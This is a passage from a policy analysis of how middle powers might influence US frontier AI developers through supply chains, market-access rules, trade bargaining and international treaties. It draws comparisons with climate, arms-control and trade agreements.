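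In principle, these countries could refuse export licences until American developers accepted safety tests. A Dutch refusal to license new machines would hurt ASML's sales at once. TSMC would then expand more slowly, but AI developers would keep the chips they already had and would notice only when new chips ran short, perhaps years later. Withholding memory would work faster because every new AI chip needs it. Either measure would hurt careful and careless developers alike, along with many companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

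The United States could also retaliate through the same supply chain. ASML's most advanced machines use light sources made in California, and chip designers around the world rely on American software. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht accepts that countries in the semiconductor supply chain have real leverage but thinks using it to halt AI development would be "economically suicidal". He adds that they might still do it if AI threatened them badly enough.

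The governments concerned seem to want cooperation with Washington. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have all joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, but only the Netherlands signed the September call. A bargain is therefore more realistic than an embargo. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that middle powers should use the United States' need for their help in beating China as leverage. They could offer reliable supplies in return for guaranteed access to models and perhaps early testing. Chatham House also counts affordable energy and leadership in regulation, alongside chip manufacturing, as sources of influence.

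### Building models together

If a coalition had a good AI model of its own, it could reject an unsafe American one and its businesses and public services would still have AI. This would make any threat to restrict sales more believable.

ECFR proposes that the EU start a club of middle powers that would do research together and share computing power. The EU plans to invest €20 billion in "AI gigafactories", supercomputing facilities for up to 100,000 advanced chips. Other members could use them if they contributed money and shared their own machines. ECFR wants the club to look for cheaper routes to the frontier, such as AI for robots, because copying the current approach would probably cost any one country too much. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* similarly suggests pooling pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large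 amounts of data. It also suggests that countries with strong legal systems could supply reliable AI to high-value industries.

Catching up with the United States and China would be hard. Ian Bremmer, head of the consultancy Eurasia Group, says in Hindustan Times' *This moment in history & role of middle powers* that building a shared, open set of AI technologies would take a lot of money and time. Even a successful project might not make AI safer, because another frontier developer could intensify the race. Leicht reports that some safety advocates have hesitated to support European model-building for this reason, though he considers it a bad one.

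### The Brussels effect and the cost of a second version

Much of the hope for market-access conditions rests on the Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread abroad because firms find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. Network Law Review traces the idea to the legal scholar Anu Bradford. People also use the term for foreign governments copying EU laws.

That kind of copying has been limited for the AI Act. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes Peru as an exception, with two laws that resemble the EU's but weak oversight. It found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. The law firm Slaughter and May sees features in common with the Act in South Korea's law and Brazil's bill, but calls the overall evidence mixed. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) argues that "experimentalist governance" better describes the Act's influence abroad. On this view, the EU offers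 one approach among several, and governments learn from one another instead of adopting a single standard.

For frontier AI, the decisions of a few companies matter more than the number of similar laws. Schwab and colleagues summarise a dispute about how those companies will respond to such laws. J. Christoph argues that they can keep one model and vary the paperwork by country. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, led companies to rebuild the systems that store and process personal data, and they then had no economic reason to run weaker systems elsewhere. But the main expense in AI is building the model, which can stay the same in every country. A developer can give European customers detailed risk assessments and disclosures, and other customers the legal minimum, at little extra cost.

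Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because reducing their risks may eventually require changing the models themselves. The EU could then influence practice worldwide, but only if it specified the changes early enough.

M. V. Iradukunda thinks the EU's voluntary Code of Practice already works this way. Its safety measures apply to the model rather than to products companies build on it. Since customising a model for each market is expensive, Iradukunda expects signatories to follow the code everywhere.

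The code's procedure gives this view some support. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that a company decides in advance how much risk is acceptable, then assesses its model. If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again, repeating this until the risk is acceptable. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists filtering the training data as a possible safeguard. If a developer removed detailed instructions for growing dangerous viruses from the training data, it would need another training run to sell a version that had learned them.

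But developers can add many safeguards without changing the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company could divide its customers by country in the same way, using strong classifiers for Europeans and weaker ones for everyone else. So even if the code requires an acceptable level of risk, the safeguards may not reach users outside the EU.

Testing and security are harder to confine to one market. Once a developer has tested a model for the EU, it knows about dangers that also apply elsewhere, even if it reports them only to EU regulators. Protecting the model's weights from theft also benefits everyone, because a stolen copy is equally dangerous wherever it came from. So Christoph is probably right about disclosures and Iradukunda about training and security, while classifiers could fit either view.

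### What developers have done so far

Anthropic's text watermark is the best evidence for the Brussels effect among AI companies. The AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content so that machines can recognise it. In August, Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced that future models would watermark their text to comply. The method slightly influences the model's choice of words, leaving a statistical pattern that software can detect. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reports that the watermark applies to supported models globally, not only in Europe.

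Slaughter and May caution that Anthropic may have wanted to avoid the high computing costs of running different models in different regions. If so, the case fits the Brussels effect well, because the effect depends on the cost of a second version, not on whether a company likes the rule. Many users complained that this rule interfered with the model's output, but Anthropic says it has no practical effect on quality.

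Other companies may not respond the same way. OpenAI has focused its efforts on images and audio rather than text, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). A watermark also doesn't stop a model from helping with a cyberattack. Companies may be less willing to apply a rule worldwide if it delays a release or removes a valuable ability.

They can also keep a product out of Europe. The most detailed evidence comes from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared EU and UK release dates with those in the United States and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

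| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta only | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delay to the top-ranked model of the day | 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus | None |
| Public models delayed or withheld, January to May 2026 | None | None |

The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the most common obstacle, especially rules on training with personal data. Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, but the EU enforced its law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. European developers could still build applications on Claude 3 Opus from the day of its American release, so even the 71-day delay affected only some users.

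Euronews (2026) reports that companies most often blame the Digital Markets Act, the AI Act or data protection rules for late European launches, depending on the product. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the delays in its data. The Act could still cause delays in the future, because its duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the study and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

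Delays have become less common, perhaps because the companies have built up their legal teams and regulators have clarified the rules. This suggests that developers usually want to enter the European market and that clear rules help them do it. It does not show how they would react to a rule that forced them to remove a profitable capability. GovAI also notes that American national security restrictions may now limit European access more than European regulation does.

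If developers become more careful, it will be hard to tell how much of the change is due to the EU, because California's Senate Bill 53 also sets safety duties for frontier developers. Leicht considers the EU code's safety chapter effective but doubts that it added enough to the Californian law to justify the effort.

### A worked example

Suppose a coalition requires a stricter version of a model. All the numbers in this example are invented, and the amounts are per year.

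- The developer makes $4 billion in profit from the coalition's market before any compliance costs.
- Tests, audits and paperwork cost $0.5 billion.
- Selling the strict version everywhere would cost the developer $1 billion in profit elsewhere, because it launches later and refuses more requests.
- Making a separate version for the coalition costs $2 billion if it needs its own training run and servers, but only $0.2 billion if an extra classifier is enough.

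| Invented case | Strict version everywhere | Separate version | Leave the market | Most profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full coalition, costly second version | $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $0 | Strict version everywhere |
| Full coalition, cheap second version | $2.5 billion | $3.3 billion | $0 | Separate version |
| Smaller coalition worth $1.2 billion, costly second version | −$0.3 billion | −$1.3 billion | $0 | Leave |
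| Smaller coalition worth $1.2 billion, cheap second version | −$0.3 billion | $0.5 billion | $0 | Separate version |

In the first case, the developer starts with $4 billion, then loses $0.5 billion to compliance and $1 billion in profit elsewhere. The remaining $2.5 billion is more than it would make with a costly second version, so it applies the coalition's rule worldwide.

A coalition's rule spreads beyond its members only if the coalition's market is worth more to a developer than the full cost of complying. A separate version for that market must also cost more than the profit the developer would lose by applying the rule elsewhere. Adding members helps most with the first condition. If a separate version is very cheap, even a large coalition may protect only its own users.

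Now suppose the United States responds with tariffs that cost the coalition's exporters $12 billion, while the members value the reduction in risk at $20 billion. The group still gains $8 billion overall. But two members with large export industries might bear $9 billion of the tariff cost and receive only $8 billion of the benefit. If those two leave to avoid the tariffs, and the developer's profit from the remaining members falls to $1.2 billion, the developer will stop selling to the remaining members or make a separate version for them.

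A country is even more tempted to leave the coalition if it expects the others to stay. As long as the developer sells the strict version everywhere, the country that left gets the safer model without paying the tariffs.

### American trade pressure on the EU

The United States has repeatedly threatened the EU over its digital rules, but mainly over laws other than the AI Act. In 2025, while the Trump administration was removing AI safety requirements at home, some European leaders called for a pause in the Act because they feared falling behind. CEPA asked whether this was a "Washington effect". American pressure may have contributed to the EU's later decision to delay the Act's duties for high-risk uses, but the new European Commission had also taken office promising simpler regulation.

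In July 2025 the United States and the EU reached a trade agreement at Turnberry, Scotland, that capped American tariffs on EU goods at 15%. But in June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries that planned new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. He also threatened tariffs on French wine because of France's existing 3% tax on technology companies' revenue.

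The following month, members of Congress asked Trump to open a trade investigation into the EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). The first limits how the largest platforms can use their market power, and the second sets duties for online services. Two days after the request, on 23 July, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act for favouring its own services in search results and restricting app developers.

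Trump announced an investigation the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). He used Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the US government to impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it finds unfair. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said Washington had tried to settle its concerns through talks, but that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire", according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens EU with trade probe over fines against US tech giants*.

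Yan Guangpu, a trade specialist, told 冯 (2026), in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, that the damage from this kind of retaliation may fall on European exporters with little connection to technology. A winemaker who loses American customers has a strong reason to ask the government to give way on AI, even if most voters support the safety rules.

The threat had some force, but it might not succeed. The US Supreme Court had struck down Trump's earlier global tariffs in February, and Engadget's *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine* points out that companies can also challenge Section 301 tariffs in court. Washington does not appear to have published any findings from the investigation into technology fines.

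On 25 November Greer proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods after a different Section 301 investigation. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) explains that the investigation concerns excess manufacturing capacity, so the tariff is not legally a punishment for digital rules. But Greer also proposed an alternative rate of 20% in case talks or existing commitments prove unsatisfactory, which gives Washington a convenient way to increase pressure in other disputes. Hearings begin on 25 January 2027.

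The EU has so far defended its position without retaliating. According to Frankl (2026), in *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück*, Commission spokesman Olof Gill rejected the claim that Europe was a source of excess capacity and said the EU expected Washington to respect the 15% ceiling. He also said talks on tariff reductions would continue.

The July threat also did not stop the AI Office from gaining its enforcement powers on schedule nine days later. But the office's known requests for information have placed little burden on frontier developers, so nobody knows whether the Commission would stand by a fine or a recall if directly threatened with tariffs.

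### Would the members stay together?

Leicht expects the EU to back down. He argues that if a rule becomes burdensome, a frontier developer can use its own economic weight and quickly ask the US administration for help. He thinks rules for foreign companies work best when officials introduce them quietly and firms get used to them gradually, as happened with the GDPR. AI is now too prominent for that, and the United States is watching for any attempt to regulate its companies from abroad.

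He also thinks such attempts backfire. American opponents of safety rules can dismiss them as European imports, and governments that use their bargaining power for a global cause neglect their own citizens' interests. He would rather middle powers invest in defences against misuse and prepare for AI's economic effects.

Leicht wrote before the September call for control, and later events support only part of his argument. The trade threats over Google's fine followed the pattern he describes. But Anthropic publicly accepted an unpopular EU rule, and several developers have asked for more oversight. A company that wants its competitors to face the same tests it does has less reason to ask Washington to oppose those tests. Public attention can also make it harder for a government to give in to trade threats, particularly after a serious incident. His doubts are most convincing for rules that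 would cost developers a lot of money or delay their best models.

His case for investing in defences is stronger. A country needs protection from AI-assisted attacks whether or not it can influence the developers, and it can build defences without its allies' agreement. But better defences will not reveal, before a model's release, what it can do, so the country still needs testing as well.

In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman doubts the idea of middle powers acting together. He argues that smaller countries are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Dependence weakens a country's threat to shut a developer out of its market, because carrying out the threat would also hurt the country. If a hospital system runs on an American model, for example, excluding the developer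 means replacing that model or doing without.

Bremmer is also sceptical. He points out that middle powers have few common interests and little bargaining power over AI. But he suggests that governments could deal with tariffs by agreeing to respond jointly when a larger power puts economic pressure on one of them, much as NATO members promise to defend each other.

In the worked example, the two exporting countries lose $1 billion overall, while the other members gain $9 billion. If the others paid them a little over $1 billion, everyone would have a reason to stay. A real agreement would be much harder, because governments would have to decide how much each country had lost and persuade their taxpayers to compensate foreign exporters.

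### How future AI progress could change the balance

The value of each source of influence depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, base four scenarios on how fast frontier AI improves and how far the best systems are ahead of open-source or other cheap alternatives, a gap they call the "frontier premium". The scenarios are Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

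Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large gap. One company or a small group builds very advanced systems with huge amounts of computing power and keeps others from copying them. The US government then has the means and the motive to restrict foreign access, as it briefly did in June 2026. A coalition would gain little by threatening to exclude American models, because Washington would already want to withhold them. The Carnegie analysts think the best option for some middle powers may be a position in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off.

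If American models are only slightly better than the alternatives, a coalition's conditions for selling in its market are more effective. The coalition can reject an American model that fails its tests and use another that is nearly as good, which hurts the developer more and the coalition less than if the gap were large. But a small gap also means that open-weight models would soon have many of the same dangerous abilities, so the coalition could have considerable influence over American companies and still be unable to control the risk.

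The analysts conclude that chokepoints are useful in almost every scenario and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. Where the right choice is unclear, they recommend keeping options open. A country could invest in a part of the supply chain that others need, adopt foreign models in the meantime and avoid depending on a single supplier. These steps would protect its access to AI, but its government would still have to decide whether to use the influence it gained to demand safer models.

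## Do agreements work when the leading power stays out?

Several major treaties have survived without the United States, and some have achieved a good deal. They did best where members benefited from their own compliance or could keep the benefits to themselves, and worst where the result depended on what the absent country did. Economists have explained much of this pattern with models of climate agreements, which also apply, with some changes, to AI.

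### Why countries leave the work to others

A cut in greenhouse gases helps every country, but the country that makes the cut pays for all of it. Each government therefore does best if the others cut emissions and it does not, which economists call free-riding. A national government can solve this problem at home by taxing everyone, but no authority can tax sovereign states.

The economist Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, started from this lack of an outside enforcer. An agreement lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. Let *M*(*k*) be what each member gains when *k* countries belong, and *O*(*k*) what each outsider gains. A group of *k* countries is stable when

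*M*(*k*) ≥ *O*(*k* − 1) and *O*(*k*) ≥ *M*(*k* + 1).

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how small such a group can be. Ten identical countries each decide whether to cut pollution. A cut costs the country that makes it 10 and gives each of the ten a benefit of 4. No country acts alone, because it would pay 10 to get 4. If three countries act together, each pays 10 and gets 12, for a gain of 2. If one left, the other two would stop cutting, because each would be paying 10 to get 8. The country that left would then lose its gain of 2, so all three stay.

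A fourth country has no reason to join. It already gets 12 from the three members' cuts and pays nothing. If it joined, it would get 16 but pay 10, leaving 6. The agreement therefore stops at three members, and the ten countries gain a total of 90, compared with 300 if all ten cooperated.

The problem gets worse when each cut brings larger benefits. If each cut gave every country a benefit of 6, two countries would be enough to make cooperation worthwhile, and a third country would rather stay out. The total gain would be 100 out of a possible 500.

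Barrett's own models are more general. In one, countries deal with one another repeatedly and can punish a defector by polluting more. But this also hurts the countries punishing it, so they will be tempted to forgive the defector and start again. The threat works only if they would rather carry it out than renegotiate. Barrett found that agreements can achieve little when many countries share the resource.

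Later researchers have found exceptions. According to *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade*, a stable agreement in the basic model has at most three signatories under standard assumptions. Stable groups can be much larger when the model includes trade in fuel and other goods, but their emissions cuts are not correspondingly deeper.

AI differs from this model in how harm arises. Climate damage depends on total emissions, so half the world can achieve part of the result. The danger from frontier AI may depend more on the least careful developer, because one dangerous model could do global harm even if every other developer is careful. A partial agreement may therefore achieve less for AI than for the climate. But some safety work benefits a country whatever others do, such as testing models and repairing its own systems to protect its hospitals and banks.

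### A club that penalises outsiders

William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, proposed making free-riding expensive. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, describes a group of countries that agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on imports from countries outside the group. In simplified form, a country joins if

*B* + *P* ≥ *C*,

where *C* is the cost of following the club's rules, *B* is the benefit the country gets from its own compliance, and *P* is the trade penalty it avoids by joining. The benefit from other members' efforts does not appear, because the country gets that either way.

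In the ten-country example, *B* is 4 and *C* is 10, so *P* must be at least 6. Suppose each country exports goods worth 30 to each of the others, and exporters bear the full cost of a tariff.

| Members already in the club | Outsider's loss at a 5% tariff | Does it join? | Outsider's loss at a 7% tariff | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | No | 6.3 | Yes |
| 5 | 7.5 | Yes | 10.5 | Yes |
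| 9 | 13.5 | Yes | 18.9 | Yes |

With a 7% tariff, the three original members attract a fourth, which raises the penalty for the countries still outside, until all ten belong. With a 5% tariff, a club of three never grows, but a club of five would grow to ten. Founders can deal with this by agreeing that the rules and penalties will start only when enough countries have signed.

Nordhaus simulated 15 regions of the world under different carbon prices and tariffs of up to 10%. Without a tariff, the only stable coalitions made minimal cuts to emissions. Small tariffs produced a large, stable coalition that cut them substantially. A tariff of a few per cent was enough to support a carbon price of $25 a tonne, but at $100 even the highest tariff did not get every region to join. Penalties can therefore sustain a moderate rule more easily than a strict one.

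These results assume that countries outside the club won't retaliate against its tariffs, which is unrealistic for AI. Nordhaus wanted governments to change trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation. The United States has repeatedly threatened tariffs over European digital rules and would probably do so again. In the example, each of the three founding members gains only 2, so a counter-tariff that cost each of them 3 would break up the club. The penalty is also weakest against a country like the United States, whose economy depends less on exports than most.

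### Treaties with and without the United States

Four well-known agreements went ahead without American membership. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which the United States joined, is a useful comparison.

| Agreement | In force since | Members | Position of the United States | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | 1999 | About 160 | Never signed | Members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines |
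| Kyoto Protocol | 2005 | 192 at its peak, most without binding targets | Signed but did not ratify | Countries that kept their targets met them, but world emissions rose |
| International Criminal Court | 2002 | About 125 | Signed, then renounced its signature | About ten convictions for war crimes or crimes against humanity |
| Pacific trade pact (CPTPP) | 2018 | 12 | Left the original pact in 2017 | Lower tariffs and common trade rules among members |
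| Montreal Protocol | 1989 | 198 | Joined and helped to lead | Use of the listed chemicals fell by about 99% |

The Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. Canada and its partners negotiated it outside the UN's usual forum, where the need for consensus had produced only weak limits. The United States, Russia, China and India stayed out. Members could still destroy their own stocks and clear their own minefields, which protected their people whatever Washington did. The Landmine Monitor, an annual survey by campaigners, recorded more than 9,000 casualties from mines and other explosive remnants in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013. The end of several wars accounts for some of that fall, and new wars had pushed the number above 6,000 by 2024.

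The United States helped the treaty by behaving partly like a member. It stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992 and paid for clearance in many countries, although it agreed to supply mines to Ukraine in 2024. Russia's absence did more damage. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the treaty in 2025 and 2026 because they feared a Russian attack and did not want to go without a weapon that Russia was using in Ukraine. The treaty could work without every military power, but members near a hostile outsider stayed only while the danger seemed remote.

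The Kyoto Protocol depended much more on the absent countries. It set emission limits for industrialised states and could take effect only once states responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. The United States accounted for about 36%. After President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, the others could not reach 55% without Russia, which gave Russia a strong bargaining position. Russia ratified in 2004, after the EU had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

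The countries that did not abandon their Kyoto targets met them between 2008 and 2012, some by buying credits and others because their industries had shrunk after the end of communism. World emissions rose anyway, because neither the United States nor China had a binding limit. IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014) reports that Nordhaus blamed the failure on countries that dropped out once cuts became costly and said, "There were no penalties for dropping out." He exaggerates the number that left, since only Canada formally withdrew, while Japan, New Zealand and Russia stayed but refused new targets. He is right that none of the four was penalized. But American ratification would not have been enough to save the protocol. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, Nordhaus notes that the promised reductions would have had limited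 effect on the climate even if countries had kept them up indefinitely.

The International Criminal Court can work without American membership, but it has great difficulty acting against a powerful outsider or an outsider's ally. It has no police and relies on governments to arrest suspects. Most of the people it has convicted led militias or rebel groups that no major power was protecting. The United States helped in some of these cases. For example, the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda surrendered at the US embassy in Rwanda in 2013, which helped send him to The Hague. But the United States imposed sanctions on court officials in 2020 over an investigation that could have covered American soldiers, and again from 2025 after the court had issued a warrant for Israel's prime minister. Mongolia, a member of the court, did not arrest Russian president Vladimir Putin when he visited in 2024,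 despite the court's warrant.

The Pacific trade pact fared best after an American withdrawal. Under the original text, countries with 85% of the group's GDP had to ratify, which gave the United States a veto. After Trump withdrew in 2017, the other eleven countries dropped that condition. They also suspended 22 provisions, many of them intellectual property protections that the United States had wanted, and kept most of the rest. Britain joined in 2024. The economist Peter Petri and colleagues estimated in 2017 that the smaller pact would raise world income by $147 billion a year, compared with $492 billion for the original.

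The members therefore lost a large share of the expected gains when the United States left, but the rest were not at risk. Members lower tariffs only for one another, so a country that stays out cannot free-ride. A coalition on AI could offer similar exclusive benefits, such as shared computing power or recognition of one another's safety tests. The Pacific countries also started with a finished text that American negotiators had spent years helping to write.

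The Montreal Protocol came close to being one of Nordhaus's clubs. Members restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that had not joined, and from 1990 they also paid developing countries' extra costs of complying. These measures helped bring in every UN member. But the United States, the largest national producer, did not need these incentives, because its government had estimated that the health benefits of phasing out the chemicals would far exceed the costs even if it acted alone. The protocol is therefore good evidence that penalties and aid can bring in other countries once the leading power has joined, but weak evidence that they can bring in the leading power.

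### Military AI

Governments have tried to limit military uses of AI through voluntary summits and at the United Nations. American support has declined in both settings, but with different effects on other countries.

The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, in 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action in The Hague that February. A similar number, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed a set of principles on human responsibility, chains of command, risk assessment and testing. Britain, France, Germany, Canada and South Korea were among the 35, but the United States and China were not.

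The fall from about 60 countries to 35 suggests that an American signature had encouraged others to sign. But the Spanish text was also more specific than earlier ones, and some governments had become less willing to limit their armed forces as wars continued in Europe and the Middle East.

UN resolutions on autonomous weapons have lost very few votes since the United States began opposing them. In 2023 the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the first resolution on these weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The UN did not list the United States among the countries opposing or abstaining that year, but by 2025 the United States was voting against. *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), from Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty, gives that year's committee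 result as 156 to 5, again with 8 abstentions. The number in favour rose to 163 in October 2026, according to the campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

The full General Assembly voted on three related texts in December 2025.

| Subject | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | The United States, Russia and Israel, among others |
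| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United States |
| AI in nuclear command and control | 118 | 9 | 44 | The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel, among others |

The result on autonomous weapons comes from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), and the other two come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The text on the military domain only arranged informal discussions in Geneva. The United States had supported a similar text a year earlier, but its delegates now said the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology and American forces, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The nuclear text, which demanded human control over the systems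 that command nuclear weapons, met much wider resistance, including from two nuclear-armed American allies, so the United States is not alone in opposing strong limits on military AI.

General Assembly resolutions are not legally binding, so a government gives up almost nothing by voting for one. Governments were more cautious about a treaty. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Two months later, they met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that limits weapons with especially cruel or indiscriminate effects. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of the year. Instead, the conference gave government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it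 should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Russia led the opposition, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian. The United States was reluctant to accept a binding treaty, but diplomats said its delegates, unlike the Russians, looked for a compromise. More than 100 countries wanted new legal rules. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye were among those preferring a non-binding agreement. Germany and Türkiye had signed the September call for mandatory testing of frontier models, which suggests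 some middle powers want stricter rules for other countries' AI companies than for their own armies.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, as governments did for landmines and for cluster munitions in 2008. They could then ban certain weapons among themselves and stop exporting them. But an autonomous weapon can give an army a much larger advantage than a landmine, so a country that expects to fight Russia would risk more by giving it up. Five countries recently left the Mine Ban Treaty, so Russia's neighbours would be unlikely to join.

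### Could a treaty limit frontier development?

No treaty limits the development of frontier AI, but researchers have drafted several. Most are a response to the possibility of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably end in disaster. Under their draft:

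- Members prohibit training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations.
- Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations need approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to keep it in a monitored facility.
- Members restrict research that would make AI more capable or make violations harder to detect.
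- They can use sanctions against countries that refuse to cooperate and, if necessary, disrupt their projects.

The limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models and a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. It would have prohibited training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. People could continue to use existing models.

Scher and colleagues also estimate how much time narrower agreements would gain. If the United States stopped alone, it might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement might last a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up. These are rough guesses, but they explain why the draft puts the two leading powers on its executive council and expects most others to follow. A coalition of other states would gain almost no time by stopping its own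 training, because it has no frontier developers to stop.

The researchers acknowledge that the political will for their plan does not exist. The United States would give up its lead, both powers would have to admit inspectors, and everyone would lose some of the benefits of better AI. Whether the plan is worthwhile depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is. The researchers consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, but a government that thought the chance negligible would see only the plan's drawbacks.

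#### A shrinking ability to stop

Peter Barnett, who helped write the draft, argues that governments should prepare to limit AI even if they do not want to do so now. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes what could make such limits impossible later. AI chips could spread to so many places that governments lose track of them, or companies could learn to train large models across many small data centres. The United States and China could also go to war, which would rule out an agreement and put both under more pressure to build powerful AI.

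More efficient training could undermine any limit on computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model as capable as one that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today could then be trained within the draft's limit after a little over four years at the slower rate, or less than fourteen months at the faster one. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into more efficient training.

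Barnett thinks the last good opportunity to control a dangerous model is during its training. A developer may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Even if a company deleted a dangerous model, it could not prove to other governments that no copy remained.

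This reasoning is useful even to those who don't share Barnett's view of the danger, because the same monitoring would help governments slow development or require safety measures. He recognises that such monitoring matters less for regulation based on liability or company reports. He expects an agreement to be easiest if the United States and China can each bring in their allies, and harder if more countries build advanced AI or act independently of both. Middle powers such as Canada and the EU want more independence and more capable AI of their own. If they succeed, they could be less vulnerable to American pressure, but a global limit could be harder to negotiate.

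#### When members may leave

Any country asked to give up a valuable technology will want to know when the limits end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines eight arms control and environmental agreements or pairs of agreements, including the Montreal Protocol. None sets out criteria for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mainly cover individual members that want to leave early.

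Finke recommends a fixed initial period in which a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development. Members could then raise the limit on computing power in stages. He judges possible conditions by how accurately they reflect the danger, how much freedom they leave governments, how easily members can verify them, and whether they have worked before. An expiry date is easy to verify, but it would arrive whether or not AI had become safe, and companies could spend the final months preparing to race ahead. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might not accept its conclusions.

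A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, a period Finke bases on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. In his typical emergency, a country outside the agreement that was far behind obtains enough chips to catch up with the members. He assumes that China and all of NATO, including the United States, have signed. If the United States stayed out, the emergency would exist from the first day, since American companies are already well ahead, and any member with serious ambitions in AI would have grounds to give notice.

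#### Proposals to start without the superpowers

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that a group of middle powers first sign a binding treaty and accept inspections, then use trade to push other countries to do the same. Members would control exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of outsiders' AI services. If a country continued dangerous research, the members would respond together with targeted sanctions, then broader embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

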